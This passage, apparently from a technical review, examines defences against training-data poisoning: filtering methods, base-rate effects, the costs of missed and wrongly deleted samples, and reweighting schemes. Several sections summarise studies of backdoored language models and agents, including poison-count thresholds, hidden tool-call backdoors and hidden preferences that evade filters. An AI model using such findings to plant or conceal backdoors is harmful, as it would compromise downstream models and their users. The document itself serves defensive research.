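A defender who can have a few samples inspected doesn't have to rely on the scores forming two groups. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that experts have verified 22 images from the poisoned CIFAR-10 data: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Training a classifier on so few examples would overfit, so the defender instead trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. They then compare every other training image with the 22. Its estimated probability of being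 poisoned is

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender deletes every image with an estimate of at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would get 2/22, or 9%. To reach the cut, it must be so close to the two poisoned examples that they outweigh the twenty clean ones.

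Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks without triggers, which aim to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. Each dataset contained 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Across nine combinations of attack and strength, SAGE deleted between 769 and 995 images on average, including 480 to 500 of the poisoned ones. Poison recall was at least 96% and the false positive rate on clean images was about 0.5% to 1%, but 35% to 51% of the deleted images were clean. Attack success was at most 5%.

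In the same tests, Meta-Sift, which ranks samples without verified examples, had a fixed limit of 1,000 deletions and never removed more than about 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average.

SAGE was less effective in other settings. On Tiny ImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though attack success still fell from 30% to 10%. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it left attack success between 13% and 46%. When Han and colleagues drew the verified clean examples at random instead of taking two from every class, SAGE deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, up from around 200. A random draw can leave a class with no clean example, so its images have none nearby to offset the two poisoned examples.

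Verifying the examples may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose pixels, but not labels, had been altered. SAGE assumes that the verified examples are correct, and the experiments did not include any that were wrong.

### TraceGuard: a cut that adapts to the dataset

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of images paired with text, such as captions. A single poisoned pair may look plausible, but a small number of them can change the model only if they push it in the same direction. TraceGuard looks for signs of this shared influence before training begins.

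The defender uses an existing pair of image and text encoders to find each sample's ten nearest neighbours by image and by text, then computes six features. Several measure whether a sample's neighbours by image also have texts similar to its own, and whether its neighbours by text also have similar images. Another counts how often a phrase occurs in the whole dataset, and the last measures whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit better with the texts of similar images.

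The defender combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each sample in the top 10%. The contrast of a group is the average count inside it minus the average count outside it. They choose one ranking and compare its top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70%. Among the groups with a contrast of at least 1, they select the fraction p that maximises

p × (contrast − 2)

For example, the top 5% with a contrast of 3 gets a value of 0.05, while the top 10% with a contrast of 2.4 gets 0.04, so the defender would choose the top 5%. If no group qualifies, the defender takes the top 1%, so this step always flags something.

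The defender then looks for a better group, such as all the samples that share an uncommon phrase, or a few samples whose feature values are far above the rest. If the new group's contrast is high enough, it replaces the first one. This can change which samples the defender removes as well as how many, so it can improve both recall and the false positive rate, which moving a threshold along one ranking cannot do. Against MP-Nav, an attack that teaches a model to mistake one concept for another, switching groups raised poison recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the clean false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

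Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. On average, it caught 98.4% of the poison (its recall) and removed 5.4% of the clean samples (its false positive rate). Recall was at least 90% in every configuration, but the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%. VDC, the existing filter with the next-highest recall, caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean samples. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard kept, attack success was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17, though one of the attacks hardly worked even without a defence.

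The researchers also replaced the adaptive cut with a fixed one of 5%. The table gives attack success from one training run per setting.

| Attack | No removal | Fixed 5% cut | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 0.9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.3% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

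This comparison is limited evidence for adapting the amount of data removed, because TraceGuard itself removed 5% against BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. The difference there comes from which samples it chose. The effect of the amount is clearer in a test where BadCLIP++ samples made up 20% of the data. A 5% cut could remove at most a quarter of them, and attack success was 97.6%. TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, including all the poison, and reduced attack success to 4.0%.

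A further control shows that the benefit did not come simply from training on less data. Removing the same number of samples at random left BadCLIP++ with an average attack success of 88.8%, compared with 4.2% with TraceGuard.

### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned samples in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that poisons only the text, but the few it missed were enough to sustain the attack. Attack success was 93.1% before filtering and 94.0% afterwards. In a separate control run, Li and colleagues used the true labels to remove only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had detected, and kept every clean sample. Attack success was 78.98%, compared with 1.55% when they removed all the poisoned samples.

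The same control showed that a loss of ordinary performance does not always come from false positives. Against Shadowcast, another attack that makes a model confuse two concepts, clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.0% after filtering. It still fell to 69.7% when the researchers removed only the detected poison. These figures come from single runs, which can vary a lot. For example, attack success for the TokenSwap attack after TraceGuard was 39.2% in the main comparison and 6.3% in the control run.

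TraceGuard also removes samples from unpoisoned data. It deleted 5–10% of each of three clean datasets and 20% of a mixture of clean data from several sources. CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, lost 5% of its samples when filtered alone but 41% as part of the mixture. A sample can thus look suspicious simply because it differs from the rest of the defender's data.

Li and colleagues varied the share of poison as well:

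| Attack | Poisoned share of the data | Poison recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Four rates below 5% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 10% | 100% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 20% | 3.4% |
| TokenSwap | 25% | 100% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | 92.1% |

At the low BadCLIP++ poisoning rates, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data each time, and all of it was clean. A low rate alone can't explain this, because in the main comparison TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ sample in a dataset that was only about 0.3% poisoned, judging by the reported removal rates. The make-up of the dataset probably mattered too, since the researchers drew new clean and poisoned samples for each rate.

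The failure against the Concept-Guided Backdoor at 20% came from selecting the wrong samples to remove. Attack success remained at 90.4%, but it fell to 0.01% when the researchers instead removed the 20% of samples ranked most suspicious. For TokenSwap at 50%, the top half of the ranking contained only 50.8% of the poison, while TraceGuard removed the same number of samples and caught 92.1%. At 25%, TraceGuard found all the poison but also deleted a third of the clean data.

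TraceGuard's detection rate can depend heavily on the encoder. It caught all the BadCLIP++ samples with one version of CLIP, a widely used image and text encoder, but only 1% with another. It can also miss attacks when a dataset contains several, because it selects a single group of samples for removal. In a dataset with both BadCLIP++ and a simple patch backdoor, it found all the BadCLIP++ samples but less than 5% of the patch samples.

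An attacker who knows the method can sometimes evade it. Li and colleagues reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1% by altering images and varying the wording, but this also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%. Using two alternative wordings in the Text-Guided Backdoor reduced recall to 12.7% and left the attack about as strong as before, though its success varied widely between runs.

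### Why most of the removed samples can be clean

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned, and TraceGuard performs at its average rates.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 246 | 4 |
| Clean samples | 5,386 | 94,364 |

The defender removes 5,632 samples, and only about 4% of them are poisoned. As in the invented dataset, the reason is the low base rate, the share of the data that is poisoned before filtering. Here there are 399 clean samples for every poisoned one. If r is the poison recall, f the clean false positive rate and π the base rate, the poisoned share of the removed samples is

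rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At the same error rates, about 27% of the removed samples would be poisoned if 2% of the data were poisoned, and about 67% if 10% were. If 0.25% of the data were poisoned, the false positive rate on clean samples would have to fall from 5.4% to about 0.25% for half of the removed samples to be poisoned.

The share of poison in the data that the defender keeps falls from 0.25% to about 0.004%, because the filter removes nearly all the poisoned samples. The filter may therefore have worked, but because 96% of the samples it removed are clean, removal is poor evidence against any particular sample or the person who supplied it.

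*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) measured a similar effect with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security flaws. Semgrep wrongly flagged 91 of 1,200 clean samples. When 20% of the samples were poisoned, it caught 149 poisoned samples and missed 91. It also flagged 38 clean ones, so 80% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score was 0.70 at that poisoning rate and between 0.40 and 0.57 when 5% to 10% of the samples were poisoned.

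Average rates can also mislead a defender about a particular dataset. If TraceGuard failed on these 100,000 samples as it did on BadCLIP++ at low poison rates, it would remove 10,000 clean samples and keep all 250 poisoned ones.

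## What missed poisons and discarded clean samples cost

In the invented dataset, removal misses 20 poisoned samples and discards 490 clean ones. Whether this is a good result depends on how much the 20 can still harm the model and how much it would have learned from the 490. The harm varies widely with the attack, and the lost learning varies widely with the kind of clean sample.

### How few poisoned samples are enough

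The success of some backdoors depends on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into the text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

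The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Attacks with 100 documents never succeeded. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

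The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to attack success. This does not fit the approximation that the parameters shift in proportion to the share of poison, probably because ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

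If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are enough for the attack to work, the recall a filter needs depends on how many the attacker inserted. To leave no more than 100, the filter must catch 60% of 250 documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. An attacker who can easily add more documents can therefore defeat a filter with a fixed recall.

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts containing a rare trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of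 the text, it did so on 1.4% of prompts.

They conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. Going from the higher rate to the lower one equals removing 99.5% of the poison at random, which in this comparison prevented most of the attack's success but not all. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate rate of 0.01% gave only 0.8%, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Attack success after a filter has removed 99% of the poison

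*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of leftover poison more directly. The classifier in the study recognises spoken commands such as "stop" and "left". The attacker added a quiet clap to 5,407 of about 85,500 training recordings and relabelled them "left". Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 99.75% of cases.

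The researchers, who knew which recordings were poisoned, then removed all but a chosen number of them. Leaving a few dozen was enough to raise attack success sharply, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. They also removed 99% of the poison in ten different ways, leaving 54 recordings each time. The standard deviation of attack success across these runs was 5.8 percentage points, so attack success does not depend only on the number of poisoned recordings left.

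Their own filter groups recordings by sound, without using the labels, and removes those whose label is in the minority in its group. It caught over 97% of the poison in most settings, but the results differed considerably:

| Trigger and target label | Poison removed | Poisoned recordings left (approx.) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap, "left" | 99.72% | 15 | 0.25% |
| Clap, "on" | 99.80% | 11 | 7.60% |
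| Music, "left" | 98.61% | 75 | 20.83% |
| Dog bark, "left" | 97.56% | 132 | 22.06% |

The attack still worked about one time in five even though the defence detected 98.6% of the poisoned samples. The problem was more extreme in the TraceGuard control by Li and colleagues, where 9% of the poison sustained an attack success rate of 79%.

### Some poisoned samples matter more than others

Poison recall counts every poisoned sample equally, but some contribute far more to a backdoor. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted how often a model "forgot" each poisoned image during training, meaning it gave the attacker's label at one point and a different label at the next. On CIFAR-10, about 62% of the poisoned images were never forgotten.

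The researchers then removed poisoned images in different orders. When they started with the least-forgotten ones, removing nearly 60% of the poison barely changed attack success. Starting with the most-forgotten ones weakened the attack much faster than removing images at random. A filter with a recall of over 50% could therefore leave the attack almost as successful as before.

This is a particular concern for defences that look for samples with a low loss. Images that the model learns early and never forgets should be the easiest for such a defence to find, but they also contribute least to the backdoor. Attackers can exploit these differences too. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a line of research on choosing which samples to poison when the number is limited.

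### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify a certain input correctly. They conjectured that, with a training set of N samples, no defence can ensure a correct answer for that input once the number of poisoned samples exceeds N/n, up to a constant factor. For a task that needs 500 samples and a dataset of 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100. The intuition is that n samples drawn from such a dataset would contain about one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can no longer count on n clean ones. They proved the relationship for several simplified problems, assuming an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples. Ordinary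 training can fail far below this limit, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that one poisoned sample can be enough for a linear model. The conjecture concerns attacks on a single chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks on general accuracy, because the same poison may not be able to affect many inputs at once.

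### Poison that filters do not recognise

Some poison survives filtering almost intact. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that uses harmless-looking training answers to give a language model a hidden preference, such as for a country or a politician. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it. The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same share as in clean data. One of these filters was a language model that had been given a full description of the attack.

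After that filter, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's chosen religion as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% after the researchers removed 10% of the samples at random. All the training data in these tests was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean samples, the attack's success depended on the share of poison, with 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data therefore dilutes this attack, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

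### The cost of discarding clean samples

Filters do not discard clean samples at random, so they can harm a model even though losing a few per cent of the clean data at random often makes little difference. An average over the whole test set can hide this damage.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes samples whose gradients lie apart from the others. EPIc removed nearly all the poison, but it removed samples from the smallest group in each dataset at a similar rate. These groups were water birds on land in Waterbirds, which contains photographs of land birds and water birds, and blond men in CelebA, which contains faces that the model must classify as blond or not blond.

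To measure the effect, the researchers compared EPIc with a version that could not remove minority samples. They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minority kept | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIc | Overall accuracy, minority kept | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
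| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

The differences on Waterbirds are no larger than the variation between the three runs of each experiment. The result on CelebA is clearer, since the model lost 14 percentage points on its worst group while its overall accuracy did not fall. Attack success was almost the same in both versions, so deleting samples from the minority did not add protection.

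Filtering can also remove all the clean samples of a class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested Co-teaching, which handles label noise by training on samples with a low loss. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image from two rare classes, and the final model's accuracy on both was zero. Correctly labelled images in these classes had a higher loss than most mislabelled ones. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images in the most common class.

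Text filters have a similar bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that filtering a mostly English collection removed much of the small amount of code in it, and suggests that technical papers with rare terms would probably be removed too. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a filter that protects the privacy of training data also removed samples from minority groups more often and made the model less useful for those groups. The effect weakened as the groups became more equal in size.

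Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that a defender who tries to compensate by giving extra weight to samples the model finds difficult can end up helping the attacker. One such method raised a backdoor's success rate on CelebA to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the group that received extra weight. Combining EPIc with these methods did not solve the problem, because a strict filter left too few minority samples to upweight, and a lenient one left poison that then gained weight.

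Trying to spare clean samples can also cause a filter to miss more poisons. Thebaud and colleagues tested a version of their filter that removes samples only from the class with the most suspicious recordings. In their main setting, this reduced the loss of clean samples from 5.5% to 0.3% but raised attack success from 0.25% to 5.15%. In another setting, with fewer poisoned recordings, the filter selected the wrong class and left all the poison in place, so the attack succeeded in 97.5% of cases.

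### A threshold from the two costs

If the defender can put a number on each error, a simple rule gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that a sample is poisoned, c_miss the cost of keeping a poisoned sample and c_discard the cost of deleting a clean one. Keeping the sample has an expected cost of p × c_miss, and deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_discard. Deleting is cheaper when

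p > c_discard / (c_discard + c_miss)

If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, which SAGE uses. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as discarding a clean sample, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A defender should then accept losing up to 99 clean samples to remove one poisoned one. In the earlier example with TraceGuard's average error rates, the defender deleted about 22 clean samples for each poisoned one, well below that limit.

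The rule needs a probability, but most suspicion scores only rank the samples. To turn a score into a probability, the defender has to know the base rate of poisoning and how common each score is among poisoned samples and among clean ones. In the invented dataset, 2% of the samples are poisoned, so without scores every sample would exceed the 1% threshold and a defender following the rule would delete the whole dataset. With scores, the defender should keep a sample only if its score is at least about twice as common among clean samples as among poisoned ones.

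That absurd result comes from treating the harm of discarding a clean sample as fixed. The first few deletions from a large class do almost no harm, but each further one does more as the remaining data shrink. A defender could set a higher c_discard for rare classes, although this would also protect any poison hidden in them.

### Why the cost of a miss is not fixed

The rule also assumes that each missed poison adds the same amount of harm. Let a(m) be the attack success rate when m poisoned samples remain. The harm from missing one more is proportional to a(m + 1) − a(m). This difference can be close to zero for most values of m and large over a narrow range.

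*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning a small set of additional weights for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned samples, the attack was barely detectable. With 19, it succeeded about half the time, and with 23, more than 90% of the time. Each additional sample between 19 and 23 therefore raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points on average, while all further samples could add less than 10 points in total. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 or fewer samples were enough for a reliable attack, so a defender cannot assume that the critical number is the same for different models.

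*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar jump at a much higher number of poisoned examples. It covered 161 training runs with a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Once a model had learned the backdoor, the backdoor's strength no longer depended on the number of poisoned examples.

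A jump of this kind can make the simple rule choose badly. Suppose the defender of the invented dataset can choose between three thresholds, with a miss costing 99 times as much as a discarded clean sample:

| Threshold | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples deleted | Cost under the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60 | 98 | 6,038 |
| Medium | 40 | 294 | 4,254 |
| Strict | 10 | 980 | 1,970 |

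If the attack needs 50 poisoned samples to work, the medium threshold already stops it, and the strict threshold, which the rule favours, deletes another 686 clean samples without benefit. If five are enough, all three thresholds fail, and the defender would have done better to delete nothing or use a different defence.

The decision therefore has to take the whole dataset into account. If H is the harm from a fully successful attack and D is the loss from all the deleted clean samples together, the defender should choose the threshold that minimises

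H × a(m) + D

where m is the number of poisoned samples that would remain. In practice, they know neither m nor the shape of a. Averaging over plausible values smooths out the jump and makes a cost per miss usable again, but only as an estimate that changes with the number of poisons thought to remain. Assuming a larger budget K protects against more misses at the price of more deleted clean samples.

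Research on a related problem suggests that eliminating a filter's last few errors can matter most. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered training text to prevent models from acquiring certain capabilities, and deliberately made the filter's classifier less accurate. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the classifier was accurate, but further errors mattered less once it was already making many.

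### How to measure the costs

Detection rates don't show how much missed poisons or discarded clean samples harm the model, so the defender has to retrain it on the filtered data and test it. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) does this for label errors, judging each detector by the test loss of a classifier trained on the samples the detector keeps. It notes that filtering could remove a minority class or group entirely, which is a reason to report results for each group as well.

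One retrained model is hard to interpret without comparisons. The speech experiments include several:

| Training data | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, nothing removed | 99.75% | 86.91% |
| Poisoned data, 30% removed at random | 99.51% | 86.03% |
| Poisoned data, exactly the poison removed | 0.25% | 94.89% |
| Poisoned data, after the filter | 0.25% | 91.37% |
| Clean data, nothing removed | – | 94.56% |
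| Clean data, after the filter | – | 93.76% |

As in the TraceGuard tests, random removal barely weakened the attack, even though it deleted about 1,600 poisoned recordings. Ideally, the random control removes exactly as many samples as the filter, which here removed only about 11% of the data.

A filter that beats random removal may still not be worth using. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested filters for annotation errors on a Russian dataset of 8,524 examples. Removing the flagged examples consistently gave better results than removing random ones, but no better than keeping everything. The flags were informative, but the benefit of removing errors did not outweigh the loss of data.

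The third row of the table comes from an oracle, a filter that uses the true poison labels to remove all the poison and nothing else. The difference between its results and the real filter's shows the combined effect of the real filter's mistakes. To separate the effects of the two kinds of mistake, an experimenter can add the control from the TraceGuard tests, which removes only the poison that the real filter caught. Any attack success that remains under this control is due to missed poison, and any further loss of accuracy under the real filter is due to discarded clean samples.

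Running the filter on clean data measures how much accuracy a defender loses when there is no attack. In the speech experiments, the filter deleted 5.45% of the clean recordings and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On the poisoned data, it deleted almost the same share of clean recordings, but accuracy was 3.5 points below the oracle's. The 15 missed poisons are unlikely to explain the difference, since attack success was equally low in both cases. Chance variation between training runs may account for part of it, so each comparison needs several runs.

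Published evaluations often omit these checks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% of the defences had been tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

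The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments. On CIFAR-100 without poison, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the defence. Accuracy with Meta-Sift was only 12.6%, but on the larger ImageNet dataset Meta-Sift kept accuracy at 66–80% and almost eliminated successful attacks. The reviewers used each defence's default settings, so some would probably perform better with tuning. When they repeated one backdoor experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

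A defender who does not know which samples are poisoned cannot build an oracle for the real attack. They can plant their own backdoor in a copy of the data and run all the comparisons on that copy, but the results apply only to attacks that resemble the planted one.

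## Reducing weights instead of removing samples: the main schemes

In the example with 250 poisoned samples among 100,000, a defender using TraceGuard at its average error rates deleted 5,386 clean samples along with 246 poisoned ones. The defender could instead have kept all the flagged samples at a reduced weight, such as 0.2. Most reweighting schemes compute a separate weight for each sample, based on its loss, an estimate of whether its label is right, a comparison with a small trusted dataset, or a second model that specialises in the backdoor.

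### The weighted counts

In the table, every flagged sample has a weight of 0.2. The table also includes a detector that flags 30% of the poisoned samples and 30% of the clean ones, so its flags give no information about which samples are poisoned.

| Detector and response | Weighted clean count | Weighted poison count | Poisoned share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99,750 | 250 | 0.25% |
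| TraceGuard's average rates, removal | 94,364 | 4 | 0.004% |
| TraceGuard's average rates, weight 0.2 | 95,441 | 53 | 0.056% |
| Uninformative flags, removal | 69,825 | 175 | 0.25% |
| Uninformative flags, weight 0.2 | 75,810 | 190 | 0.25% |

With the good detector, reweighting recovers about 1% of the clean data but leaves 13 times as much poison as removal does. Neither removal nor reweighting changes the poisoned share when the detector is uninformative. Reweighting does less damage in that case because it keeps the equivalent of 5,985 more clean samples, but ignoring the flags would be better still.

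These counts are additive, so five samples at a weight of 0.2 count the same as one at full weight. If influence really worked this way, an intermediate weight for the whole flagged group would never be the best choice, because any increase in weight would bring back clean and poisoned samples in the same ratio, about 22 to 1. The defender should then restore full weight if that ratio is acceptable and remove the group otherwise.

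An intermediate weight can be better than full weight or removal if the influence of samples is not additive. For example, the first few recovered samples of a rare class may help more than later ones, or an attack may fail below a certain amount of poison. Intermediate weights are also useful because some flagged samples are more suspicious than others. However, the effect of a reduced weight may fade during long training.

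### Weights from the loss

Self-paced learning trains a model on easy samples first and adds harder ones later. It chooses the weights and the model's parameters together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *SPLBoost*, give the quantity to minimise as

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − λ Σ wᵢ

The first sum alone would be smallest if every weight were zero, so the second one rewards keeping samples. The defender alternates between training the model on the weighted loss with the weights fixed and choosing the best weights with the model fixed. Sample i contributes wᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ) to the total, so its best weight is 1 if its loss is below λ and 0 if its loss is higher, which is the hard rule. The defender raises λ over time to admit more difficult samples.

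To get graded weights, the defender replaces the reward −λwᵢ with λ(½wᵢ² − wᵢ). The best weight is then

wᵢ = 1 − ℓᵢ/λ

for losses below λ, and zero for the rest. A more general version raises 1 − ℓᵢ/λ to the power 1/(t − 1). Setting t to 2 gives the linear rule, and larger values bring it closer to the hard rule. (Soft-Trim-K, the soft rule that Yang and colleagues designed for flipped preferences, has a similar setting.) With λ = 2, the rules give these weights:

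| Loss | Hard rule | Linear rule | Power rule, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the soft rules therefore remove every sample with a loss of λ or more.

Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, compared self-paced learning with other methods on CIFAR-10 with randomly replaced labels. When 40% of the labels were noisy, self-paced learning raised accuracy from 68.1% to 86.4%. At 60% noise, accuracy was 53.1% with or without it. On data without noise, it reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.0% to 59.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Difficult clean samples have a high loss too, and a task with many classes probably has more of them.

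With most backdoors, these rules give poisoned samples more weight than clean ones, because poisoned samples tend to have a low loss. Suppose the 250 poisoned samples have a loss of 0.05 and the clean ones a loss of 1. With λ = 2, the linear rule gives each poisoned sample a weight of 0.975 and each clean one a weight of 0.5, so the poisoned share of the total weight almost doubles, from 0.25% to 0.49%.

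Rare classes cause a similar conflict. Shu and colleagues point out that methods for unbalanced data, such as the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, raise the weights of samples with a high loss because these often come from small classes. A defender whose data are both noisy and unbalanced would need to raise and lower the weights of high-loss samples at the same time.

### Weights from the probability that a label is right

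Instead of choosing a function of the loss by hand, a defender can estimate how likely each label is to be right and use that probability as the weight. If π is the share of labels that are right, Bayes' rule gives

wᵢ = π f₁(sᵢ) / (π f₁(sᵢ) + (1 − π) f₀(sᵢ))

where sᵢ is the sample's score, and f₁ and f₀ describe how common that score is among right and wrong labels. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Rectify for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, describe a method that estimates the two groups by fitting a mixture of two beta distributions, which are flexible curves on the range from 0 to 1, to the losses. It combines this with "bootstrapping", in which the model trains towards a mixture of the given label and its own prediction. A doubtful sample then still contributes to training, but its label counts for less.

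Probability weights suit label noise, where a large share of the labels may be wrong. They offer little protection against rare poison, even if the probabilities are accurate. In the example with TraceGuard's average rates, only 4.4% of the flagged samples are poisoned. If the defender weighted each flagged sample by its 95.6% chance of being clean, the weighted poison count would fall only from 250 to about 239. A weight of 0.2 is far lower than that probability, and it makes sense only if missing a poisoned sample does much more harm than discarding a clean one.

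A simpler scheme uses the probability p that the model itself gives to the label. The generalised cross-entropy loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, a label to which the model gives a probability of 81% has a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 0.1. At q = 1 the loss becomes 1 − p, which is the score that HARVEY uses apart from a constant. As q approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary loss, in which every sample has full weight.

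Reliability-weighted DPO applies a similar idea to preference pairs. All such schemes rely on a model trained on the suspect data. Once that model has learned a backdoor, it gives the attacker's labels a high probability, so the poisoned samples get nearly full weight.

### Weights learned from a small trusted set

If the defender has a few samples that they trust, they can give weight to the training samples that improve performance on the trusted ones. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, do this at every training step:

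1. The defender draws a batch of training samples and gives each one a trial weight εᵢ, which starts at zero.
2. They write the parameters after one training step as a function of these weights, θ − α Σ εᵢ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of sample i and α is the step size.
3. They calculate how a small increase in each εᵢ would change the loss on the trusted samples.
4. A sample that would lower this loss gets a weight in proportion to the reduction, and a sample that would raise it gets zero. The defender rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the real training step.

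The result of the third step has a simple form. If v is the average gradient of the trusted samples, then before rescaling the weight is proportional to

max(0, v · gᵢ)

A sample gets a high weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient from the trusted data, and zero weight if it points the opposite way. Calculating the weights roughly triples the training time.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random, and with 1,000 trusted images, this method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%. But random weights, which ignored the data, achieved 86.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights make the wrong labels harder to memorise. The gain over ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that the method identifies wrong labels.

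A second experiment is better evidence. All the wrong labels were for the same class, as they often are in an attack, and the defender had ten trusted images per class. Accuracy was 69.5% with random weights and 86.7% with learned weights. Stopping an ordinary model's main training early and then training it further on the trusted images gave 85.2%, so most of the benefit was available without any weights. With only 15 trusted images in total, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

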